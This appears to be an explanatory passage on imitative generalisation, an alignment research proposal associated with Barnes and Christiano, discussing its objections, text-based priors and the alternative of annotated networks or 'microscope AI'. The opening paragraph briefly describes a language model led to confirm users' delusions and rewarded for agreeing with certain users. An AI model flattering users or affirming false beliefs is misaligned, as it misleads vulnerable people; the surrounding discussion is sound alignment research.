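One of the phrases left in the sanitised prompts, advice to use words like "Quantum", led a language model to confirm delusions. But people who saw only that advice could do little better than guess which users the model is rewarded for agreeing with. With people as executors, the advice would score badly and a plain statement about trusting users would score well.

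A false text could also offset people's faults. If people also gave up on logic puzzles too soon, being told that every puzzle has a definite answer might make them more accurate. The plausibility term would help only if they found that claim hard to believe. The search could also choose a plausible sentence about a mere correlate, such as the one about hyperlinks in spam. The method also puts surprising truths at a disadvantage, so it would need more data to discover a rule like the one in HypoBench that admits students with an F in mathematics.

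### Objections to the proposal

Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that nobody had a version in mind that seemed likely to work, although some "completely impractical" versions would do roughly the right thing.

Part of the difficulty is the search, since text has no gradient. Barnes suggests letting people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate them. iPrompt and GEPA similarly use language models to write candidates. But those methods look for a sentence or a few pages, and the proposal may need far longer texts. Christiano imagined that z could be a whole library, with other models finding the relevant passages or debating what follows from them.

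*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a long text makes P(z) much harder to estimate than the other term. A person may need only a few passages to label one photo, but estimating P(z) requires judging the plausibility of the entire text, and a person can read only a small part of it.

Barnes thinks the biggest problem with text is that words may be an inefficient way to convey some kinds of knowledge. A text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how to write usable instructions about protein folding. The same limit, on a much smaller scale, may have kept GEPA's prompts from performing as well as reinforcement learning.

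One alternative is to let z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. People could then use a part that detects fluffy coats without knowing how it works. But the notes have to be right, and a wrong note wouldn't make the network any worse at predicting the labels in D. If someone labelled a snow detector "husky detector", people would have to find the mistake by examining the network's structure, for example by seeing that the detector responds to snow and not to ears or fur.

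Christiano later moved towards this view and wrote that z would have to reflect the structure of the network people are trying to understand. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the idea, thought in 2022 that z would probably end up being a network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then turn into "microscope AI", Chris Olah's idea of training a network and studying what it has learned instead of using it to make decisions. In that case, people would have to interpret a neural network rather than read a text.
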